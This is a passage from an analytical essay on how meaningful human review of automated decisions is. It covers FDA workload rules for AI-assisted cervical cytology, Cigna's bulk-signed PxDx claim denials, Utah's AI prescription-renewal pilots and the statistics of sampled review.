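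In *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (2012), FDA scientist Faison explained the agency's calculation. Reviewing 100 slides in 480 minutes allows 4.8 minutes per slide. In the ThinPrep trial, readers went on to a full review for 22% of slides. On a 200-slide day that means 44 full reviews, which take about 211 minutes and leave 269 minutes for 200 sets of fields, or about 1.35 minutes per set. For FocalPoint, 170 slides a day and a 31% full-review rate give almost exactly the same time per set. By this calculation, looking at the fields takes about 0.28 times as long as a full review, and looking at the fields and then doing a full review takes about 1.28 times as long.

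The FDA rounded these up to 0.5 and 1.5, which Faison called "simpler and safer". The official weights imply 2.4 minutes for the fields, 4.8 for a full slide and 7.2 for both.

The agreement between the two trials is less reassuring than it looks, because both calculations use the 4.8 minutes from the legal limit, which rests on expert opinion. The figures of 200 and 170 were also generous. According to Faison, the trials' analysts left out data from readers whose accuracy had dropped, took an hourly rate from around the 85th to 90th percentile, and multiplied it by eight with no allowance for breaks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 cytotechnologists. Gutierrez reported that their median time for a full review was consistent with a limit of about 100 slides, while the 75th-percentile time could require a lower limit.

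The change cut the permitted workload, although the official ceiling stayed at 100. A ThinPrep reader who reviews 22% of slides in full reaches the ceiling at about 139 slides instead of 200.

### One day's work under three counting rules

Suppose a cytotechnologist reviews 140 slides in an eight-hour day. The fields look normal on 100 of them, and the reader stops there. They look suspicious on another 30, and the reader then examines the full slide. The other 10 never go through the imager, and the reader examines them in full.

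| Counting rule | Day's total | Limit | Share of limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each slide once (2002 label) | 140, of which 40 in full | 200, of which 100 in full | 70% |
| Weights from the trial times (0.28, 1.28, 1) | about 76 | 100 | 76% |
| FDA weights (0.5, 1.5, 1) | 105 | 100 | 105% |

The reader has nearly a third of the day's allowance left under the old label but has exceeded the limit under the FDA's weights. Coverage also varies widely with the counting method. The reader looked at all 140 slides, so coverage by slide is 100%, but only 40 slides, or 29%, had a full review. The reader saw 7,000 of 16,800 fields, or 42%.

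The weight of 0.5 measures only the reader's time. A fields-only look covers 18% of the slide, takes between a quarter and a half of the time of a full reading, and in Cytyc's trial led to at least as many detections. No single number can represent area, time and detections together, but time is the right measure for reviewer capacity. If a tool highlights 20 lines in a long code change and the reviewer reads only those, a company can tell how full the reviewer's day is from time weights but not from a count of approvals. It would still need to test separately whether the tool highlights the right lines.

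### Speed and missed abnormalities

Whether the ceiling protects patients depends on how quickly accuracy falls as readers speed up. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked three ThinPrep readers to raise their output over three phases and found that accuracy dropped significantly above 100 slides a day. A similar study of three readers using FocalPoint had much the same result. Six readers is a small sample, but each was compared with their own slower work, which removes differences in skill between readers.

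Elsheikh reports that most of the missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields on display. In those cases, the machine had picked the right place, and the reader looked at it but missed the abnormality. A log would record those slides as reviewed, and a better selection algorithm would not fix the reader's error.

Elsheikh (2012) compared published results by workload, counting every slide as one. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the imager consistently helped readers find high-grade lesions, the most serious abnormalities short of cancer. Above about 100, detection of these lesions could fall. He concluded in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, that faster reading cancels out the sensitivity gained from imaging, and that the FDA's limit is too high for most readers. In statistical models of earlier results, the decline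 starts at about 30 slides a day for some slides read by hand, though readers vary widely.

Much of the case for machine guidance depends on how hurried the manual readers in the comparison were. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* re-analysed three large trials. Compared with all manual screening, automated screening had a relative sensitivity of 1.07, so it found slightly more abnormalities. But it found fewer than manual readers who worked under six hours a day, read at most 50 slides and spent at least six minutes on each, with a relative sensitivity of 0.81. A laboratory that adopts a machine because it matches manual reading may therefore get only the sensitivity of hurried readers.

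Other countries set lower limits than the United States. PathologyOutlines, an online reference work, lists daily limits of 32 slides in the United Kingdom, 25 to 50 in Italy, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. It also cites an American Society of Cytopathology guideline that recommends under seven hours of screening a day and an average below 70 slides. Gill, a consultant, wrote in *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012) that almost any limit below the American ones would be an improvement, but that changing the number alone would not be enough.

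### What re-reading a tenth of the negatives finds

Cytyc's trial allows a rough estimate of what the 10% re-check catches. The pathologists' judgements imply that about 692 slides were abnormal, and readers in the manual arm called about 169 of those negative. They correctly called about 8,640 normal slides negative, so about 1.9% of their negative readings were wrong.

A random 10% of the negatives is about 880 slides, of which 17 would be abnormal. If the second reader also catches 76% of abnormal slides, that reader finds 13 of the 169 misses, or 8%, and 156 women still get a wrong result. The true yield is probably lower, because a slide that one person missed tends to be hard to read. Most of the misses were in the mildest category, and manual readers called only six of 138 high-grade slides negative. Faison also lists a 10% re-check in the trial's manual arm, so some misses may have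 been corrected before this count.

The pathologists re-read 428 slides drawn at random from the 8,550 that both arms had called negative, and found mild abnormalities in three. That suggests about 60 such slides among all 8,550, although with only three found, the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 175. Including high-risk patients in the re-check should turn up more abnormalities, but it makes the result harder to extrapolate to the slides nobody re-read.

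The re-check therefore catches few errors and is more useful for assessing the readers. A cytotechnologist who reads 60 slides a day for six months produces roughly 6,600 negatives, and the re-check covers 660 of them. At the trial's error rate, it would find about 10 misses, though chance alone could put the number between about 4 and 16. So the supervisor could spot a reader who misses twice as many abnormalities as colleagues do, but not one who misses 20% more. The supervisor must use these results, along with the pathologists' corrections, when resetting each reader's personal limit.

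The re-check also takes up capacity, because a re-read by hand counts as a full slide. If one reader reports 200 fields-only negatives, the daily maximum, the 20 resulting re-reads use a fifth of another reader's daily allowance.

### The AI system authorised in 2024

In January 2024 the FDA authorised a successor from Hologic, which now sells the ThinPrep line. Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024) reproduces the agency's account of how it works. A scanner images the whole slide, which holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells. A neural network picks the cells or clusters most likely to matter and shows them in a gallery of 30 tiles, arranged in five rows of six, with six more available per row. The reader must review the whole gallery, can browse the full image beside it, and checks the glass slide if in doubt. If each tile held one cell, the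 main gallery would show at most 0.6% of the cells. The network does not change after authorisation, so laboratories use the version that Hologic tested.

In Hologic's study, three teams at each of four laboratories read the same 1,994 slides by hand, then with the older imager, then with the AI. Readers using the AI called 8.3% of abnormal slides negative, compared with 9.9% by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity for high-grade lesions and cancer combined rose from 74.0% to 81.5%, a statistically significant increase. False alarms at that level nearly doubled, from 140 to 259 in about 5,000 readings.

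That gain came almost entirely from one laboratory, where readers caught 54% of these slides by hand and 84% with the AI. In the other three combined, readers caught 80.1% by hand and 80.7% with the AI, though one of the three did ten points worse with it. The AI reading always came last, at least two weeks after the previous one, so readers may have remembered some slides. About a third of the slides were abnormal, compared with 7% in the ThinPrep trial. Readers in routine work see far fewer abnormalities and may be less alert.

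The FDA kept the 2010 weights. An AI-assisted case counts as 0.5, or 1.5 if it also needs the glass slide, so a reader who never uses the glass slide may review 200 cases a day, the number on Cytyc's label in 2002. Over an eight-hour day, that allows 144 seconds per case. Eleven of the study's 12 readers had median times below that. The fastest, with a median of 46 seconds, could review 200 typical cases in about two and a half hours, so the limit barely constrains that reader's speed.

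Hologic found almost no link between reading time and sensitivity across the 12 readers. This does not contradict the studies in which individual readers sped up, because a quick reader may be a skilled one, and comparing different readers can't show what happens when one of them goes faster.

Some regulators set tighter terms. New York State has required laboratories to assess readers every three months during their first year on a semi-automated device, and has capped each reader at 80 cervical slides a day, or 96 for an accurate reader with the director's written approval. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), issued that August, proposed to keep the three-month assessments, raise the cap to 100 and drop the approval procedure.

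## Insurance denials signed in bulk

In March 2023, the US news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had been spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment denial they signed. By comparison, US rules require a laboratory worker who reads 100 smear slides to spend at least eight hours on them.

Laws and regulations in many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. Cigna employs doctors, called medical directors, to do this. For about 50 cheap tests and procedures, it also uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's practice bills Cigna with one code for the treatment and another for the patient's condition. If that pair is on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the software approves payment. If not, the claim goes to a medical director in a batch. "We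 literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

PxDx is far simpler than a language model, but the dispute is over the human review step, which a company could set up the same way for any AI system.

### Checking the reported figures

ProPublica used internal Cigna documents, including a spreadsheet of the number of PxDx cases each medical director handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. The documents show more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, or about 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each. The former doctor's figure of ten seconds per batch would mean 0.2 seconds per claim, so the 1.2-second average may include slower work, or the documents may measure time differently.

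The number of denials is enough to show how little time doctors could have spent on each claim, even without the 1.2-second figure. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two months contain about 40 working days, so a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had at most 9.5 seconds per claim. Two other directors denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 claims in the same period. Together, the three signed at least 264,000 denials, probably most of the total.

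Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply on its website, Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes and uses no AI or algorithm, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. It says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the software's refusals make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It adds that a practice can resubmit a refused claim with a different code, and that most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them. Cigna (2023) made similar points in a July press release. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says a physician individually reviews mismatched claims, at most 50 at a time.

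Neither the website nor the press release gives a review time, but Cigna's percentages are consistent with the reported count. If 300,000 refusals are under 1% of claims, Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in the two months, or nearly two for each of its 18 million members. If those refusals are the 6% of claims that the software checked and did not pay, it checked about five million. In that case, a person signed off on every refusal, but on none of the payments that made up the other 94% of the software's decisions. Leaving the payments unchecked is reasonable, since a wrong payment costs the health plan a modest sum and does little harm to the patient.

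### What 1.2 seconds allows

Nominal coverage of the refusals was 100%. The average time also limits how high effective coverage could have been. Suppose a proper look takes at least *m* seconds. Even if the doctors spent no time at all on the other claims, the share that got a proper look cannot exceed

average time ÷ *m*

This holds no matter how unevenly the doctors spread their time. The right value of *m* depends on the task. At 250 words a minute, a doctor can read five words in 1.2 seconds. For a full medical review, Cigna's own figures offer a benchmark. Rucker and Armstrong report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that the company tracked the minutes its doctors spent on decisions. According to a passage of their article quoted on the blog Angry Bear, the "handle time" for approving a treatment in advance was four minutes in early 2022. Cigna described handle times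 as averages, while Debby Day, the doctor of the title, and others described them as maximums. These requests are usually for more expensive care, so four minutes is probably too strict a standard for a $350 blood test.

| Least time for a proper look | Largest possible effective coverage | Claims out of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (compare the two codes) | 24% | 72,000 |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 36,000 |
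| 1 minute (skim a short note) | 2% | 6,000 |
| 4 minutes (Cigna's handle time) | 0.5% | 1,500 |

Even the 24% overstates coverage, because the software already compares codes reliably. The errors that matter are a wrong code from the practice, or a patient with a good reason for the care that Cigna's list leaves out. A doctor can find these only in the patient's file. According to former employees, the medical directors did not open it, so effective coverage of these errors was close to zero regardless of how fast the directors worked.

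ProPublica describes a patient, Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor ordered a vitamin D test for bone pain and found a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting a deficiency requires a test. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor seems to have consulted the records and still got it wrong, so opening the file is necessary but not sufficient for a correct decision.

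### Why the shallow review paid

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who led the creation of PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives put the cost of processing a denial at up to a few hundred dollars. In Deming's terms, checking these claims cost more than the errors it would prevent, so Cigna did not check them. PxDx made denials cheap by removing most of the doctor's work.

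A 2014 Cigna presentation considered adding a nerve test to the list. The company expected this to produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a conventional review cost a few hundred dollars, refusing these claims after such a review would have lost money.

The break-even error rate also depends on who bears the cost of an error. If a careful four-minute check costs $10 and a wrong refusal costs a patient or doctor $350, the break-even rate is about 2.9%. But Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. If the insurer pays for a wrong refusal only when somebody appeals and wins, the error costs it $17.50 on average, and the break-even rate rises to 57%. An organisation that counts only its own costs can therefore follow the all-or-none rule correctly and still review far too little.

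Cigna gives a different account of the motive. It says the savings go to employers and other clients, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, Cigna quoted Muney's explanation in court that the process was meant to stop claims for unneeded or harmful care. He may be right about many of those claims. The vitamin D case is only one example, and no published figure gives the share of PxDx refusals that were wrong.

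### Measuring depth

Approving work without examining it is usually called rubber-stamping. Review times can reveal it, but their distribution matters more than the average. If half the reviews take three minutes and half take one second, the average is about 90 seconds even though half the items went unread. Review times are also easy to fake, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Targets can also push reviewers to work faster, and Day told Rucker and Armstrong that denying was how doctors hit their numbers.

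The opening rate, the share of items for which the reviewer opened the underlying file, is a cruder measure but harder to dispute. Reviewers must open a file to read it, though they may not read every file they open, so the opening rate is a ceiling on effective coverage for any error that shows up only in the file. Most case-management software could log file openings automatically, and such a log would do much to settle the dispute between Cigna and its former doctors.

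The refusal rate, or override rate, is how often reviewers reject or change what the machine proposes. (For PxDx a refusal in this sense would be a doctor deciding to pay after all. ProPublica's spreadsheet counts only denials, so the rate is unknown.) If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors and never reject good work, the refusal rate is *p·d*. Very different situations can give the same product:

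| Per 1,000 outputs | Good system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 5 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 10% |
| Refusals | 5 | 5 |
| Escaped errors | 0 | 45 |

A manager can't tell from a 0.5% refusal rate which column applies. A second person could find out by carefully re-reading 300 randomly chosen approvals, because about 14 would be wrong in the poor system and none in the good one. Planting errors would also distinguish the two systems, because it measures *d* directly. Appeals are a weaker check, because the people who appeal tend to have the strongest cases. Code approvals without comments are ambiguous in the same way as a low refusal rate.

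Comparing reviewers helps if the organisation assigns cases at random. Suppose two people each review 1,000 similar cases, and one refuses 4% while the other refuses 1%. Chance would almost never produce that gap, so they must be applying different standards or paying different amounts of attention. Someone has to re-read the cases to find out which of them is right. Comparing volumes also helps. ProPublica reports, from testimony in a case involving the insurer Aetna, that a single medical director can decide 10,000 cases a year. The busiest Cigna director signed about six times that number in one month. The Cigna work was probably simpler, but a gap that large deserves an explanation. Comparison fails when every reviewer is equally inattentive, because then nobody stands out.

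### Experiments on hurried reviewers

The smear studies found that readers missed more when they sped up. Evidence on people checking AI advice under time pressure is more mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The AI improved their results overall, but they gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice when it happened. With 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency.

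The effort needed to disagree may matter as much as the time available for review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants also had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. The participants were not professionals with a licence at stake, so the effect may differ in size for doctors. But the incentive looks similar when a doctor can sign a batch of 50 denials with one click and has to open a file to remove one claim from it.

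### How the law tells real review from token review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee sign every decision. Human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

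The EU's Court of Justice extended this in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A process may therefore still count as automated even if a person signs off later. As ProPublica describes them, Cigna's medical directors had the authority and competence that the 2018 guidelines call for, but not the data.

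California's health code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. A newer state law, SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires the professional to review the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and their individual circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not AI. It does not set a minimum reading time, and a regulator would need something like a log of when reviewers opened each file to prove a violation. Many employers fund their own health plans, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules.

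Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, before SB 1120 existed. Cigna argued that doctors made the decisions, as its plans promised, because doctors used the software. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision cannot mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the state law, he wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds per request allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm. A judge has to take the plaintiffs' account as true at this stage, so the order does not establish that it is.

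Cigna won part of the motion. The judge dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits. He also dismissed the other claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, because Cigna presented evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills and they offered no evidence to the contrary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A parallel suit is under way in Connecticut. Cigna called it a baseless "copycat", according to Healthcare Dive.

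By August 2026 the California case had two named plaintiffs left, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the schedule the parties proposed in August, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the doctors signed those 300,000 refusals.

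## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Under a written agreement in Utah, an AI system renews prescriptions while physicians check every renewal at first and, if the results are good, only a sample later. Utah has been more open about cutting review than Cigna, which kept a doctor's signature on every refused claim though its doctors had almost no time to review them.

### The agreement and its three phases

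Doctronic, a US telehealth company, owns the system. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived those restrictions, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the agreement is titled a draft, the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

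A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the photograph against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it authorises a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances.

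| Phase | Whose renewals | When a physician looks | Review coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | 100% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | 100% |
| 3 | Everyone later | Afterwards, in a monthly review | 5–10% |

Coverage stays at 100% in phase 2, but physicians can no longer stop a wrong renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The agreement sets no deadline for the later review, so the patient may have taken some of the pills by then. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision, which means at least 1,000 reviews instead of about 100.

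Every renewal carries a physician's name in all three phases. The agreement protects a provider from discipline for acting "solely by being the named prescriber". Counting the renewals that carry a physician's name would show 100% coverage even in phase 3, when physicians will review 5–10% of renewals.

### Patients, prescriptions or drug groups

Accounts of the pilot disagree about whether the number 250 refers to patients or prescriptions. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, uses patients, as does the signed agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) says that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class.

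According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office's account of the old rule differs from the signed text, which counts patients rather than prescriptions. Each move to phase 2 also needs the office's approval.

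The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those are the groups, the change means nine times as many checks before release. Counting patients gives a number in between, because many patients renew more than one drug.

| How the first 250 are counted | Renewals checked before release |
|---|---|
| 250 prescriptions in total | 250 |
| 250 patients with two renewals each | 500 |
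| 250 prescriptions in each of nine groups | 2,250 |

The group rule also prevents reviews of common drugs from counting toward the requirement for riskier ones. Five of the 192 drugs are in the class for blood thinners. If patients requested every drug equally often, 250 reviews across all drugs would include six or seven renewals from that class. Even if all of those were correct, the true error rate for blood thinners could be more than a third. Under the new rule, physicians have to check 250 blood thinner renewals before full review of that group can end. A group of drugs that few patients use may stay under full review for the whole pilot.

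### What a run of clean reviews proves

Suppose physicians review *n* renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is approximately

p = 3/n

The upper bound on the true rate is 1.2% after 250 clean reviews and 0.3% after 1,000. If the true rate were above the bound, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of every review being clean. The same rule gave the 9% for the 33 cancer slides in Cytyc's trial.

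The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, the bound doubles, to 2.4% for 250 reviews. The rule also assumes that the reviewed cases resemble later ones. The first patients to try an AI prescriber chose to do so and may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than later patients. The system may also change, because the agreement provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes to further train the AI.

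### Legion Health's pass marks

Doctronic's agreement uses the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah's similar agreement with Legion Health, which covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, sets minimums for two stages of review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before release and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after release and must agree in more than 99%, and then they check random samples each month.

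Agreement above 98% on 250 cases allows up to four disagreements, and agreement above 99% on 1,000 cases allows up to nine. When reviewers find some errors, the upper bound is calculated the same way, using the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer instead of the chance of seeing none.

| Reviews | Disagreements | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 250 | 4 | 1.6% | about 3.6% |
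| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | about 1.6% |

Legion could therefore pass the first stage with a true disagreement rate well above the 2% that the pass mark suggests. In Dodge and Romig's factory terms, the first stage is a sample of 250 with up to four defects allowed. A system with a true rate of 2% would pass about 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time. A system with a rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time. The second stage is stricter and catches most of the weak systems that pass the first, but by then the renewals have already gone out.

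These numbers give little information about rare, severe errors. If one renewal in 10,000 seriously injured a patient, 1,250 reviews would have about a 12% chance of including at least one such case. Physicians would need about 30,000 reviews with no such case to put the upper bound on their rate at one in 10,000. The state would probably learn of such an error first from the patient or a pharmacist, and the agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of. A pass mark based on agreement also gives a dangerous renewal the same weight as a minor disagreement over a missing test.

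The monthly samples that follow are less likely to catch a rise in errors when they are small. If Doctronic's system renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month, a 5% sample is 100 reviews. If an update had raised the error rate to 5%, those reviews would almost certainly include a mistake. With 200 renewals, the sample would be only ten reviews, and 60% of the time it would include no mistakes. A minimum number of reviews would be a better rule than a percentage. Doctronic's agreement also doesn't say that the monthly sample must be random, although state officials describe it that way.

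### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the agreement rate as 97%. Both figures are correct. The higher one also counts agreement by a second physician, who reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information.

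The 91% rate is the better measure of agreement because second physicians saw only the disputed cases, so their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI only about 83% of the time.

The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a physician without recommending renewal, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

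| What happened | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither agreed | 2 |
| AI referred the case, physician agreed | 19 |
| AI referred the case, physician found this overcautious | 9 |

The AI and the first physician thus came to the same conclusion on about 85 requests in 100. Before the pilot, Doctronic had cited a 99.2% match between its AI's treatment plans and those of clinicians. That figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, a different task, and the company's founders were among the study's authors. Both the 91% and the 97% would fall short of Legion's pass mark of 98%. Utah also has an acne-treatment pilot, run by Nolla Health, in which two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first and the pass mark is 95%.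 Only the 97% would meet that mark.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small. They objected often enough to show that they were doing more than clicking through, unlike the doctors described in the accounts of Cigna. But the company has a financial reason to want its physicians to agree with the AI. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, while two minutes of a physician's time costs $5 at $150 an hour. The price would not cover a careful review of every renewal, so Doctronic has more to gain from reaching phase 3 than from staying in phase 1. The monthly reports that the agreement requires include physicians' agreement rates but not their review times.

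The reviewers also worked mainly from what the AI had collected. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists information that a full health record can contain but a Surescripts record does not reliably show, including recent blood tests, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. If a patient fails to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician may agree on a renewal that the full record would have ruled out. The office responds that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, because covering clinicians work through queues of requests with limited review. That comparison is fair for many patients, but the office also concedes that full records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

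Coverage in phase 3 will depend partly on how often the AI refers requests to physicians. If it still refers 28% of requests and physicians sample 10% of its renewals, they will see about 35% of all requests but only 10% of the renewals the AI issues on its own. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that it had been overcautious about. If the AI approved all of those cases, physicians would see about 27% of requests while still sampling 10% of its renewals.

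### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill needs a new clinical assessment, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state had not consulted it before going ahead.

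The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal before release. They said practising specialists had vetted the plan, and they invited the Board to examine the results.

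This answers the Board's worry about phase 1 but not about phases 2 and 3, because it relies on a safeguard that the agreement later removes. The office's May memorandum has a similar weakness. In it, the office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, but not require either. One reason was that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Another was that the drug list left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memorandum the office proposed blood tests for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, which is on the list.

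The memorandum's other proposals fit the risks better. For three common blood thinners, it called for questions about bleeding before every refill, with any positive answer going to a physician. It also proposed a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90, and a physician review twice a year after that. These checks would continue in phase 3, so the riskier drugs would still get some human review regardless of the random sample. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The office has since removed it and a headache medicine containing butalbital, leaving 190 drugs.

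### Where the pilots stand

After the pilot had run for about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months after the agreement was signed, the pilot was still in phase 1.

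The state has since set up a joint working group with the Board and started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the Board, claims that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published five-month figures can't confirm this, because they include second opinions only on disputed cases. A blind second reading of a random sample would test the claim. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

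Doctronic's 12-month term ends in late October 2026, and the office must decide on any extension. The programme is growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and says that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. In its slides, the state also asks the Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

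## Breast screening and financial audit

A random sample like the one planned for Utah's later renewals spreads review evenly, but some outputs are much more worth checking than others. In Deming's terms, leaving an output unreviewed costs *p·k2* on average, where *p* is its chance of being wrong and *k2* is the cost of the error. Reviewers with limited time can therefore concentrate on outputs with a high *p* or a high *k2*. A Swedish breast-screening trial used an AI risk score to pick the images most likely to show cancer. Financial auditors choose invoices by the amount of money on them.

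### The MASAI trial

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. The radiologist who reads it decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for roughly 2,300 extra readings, or 45 hours of work at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

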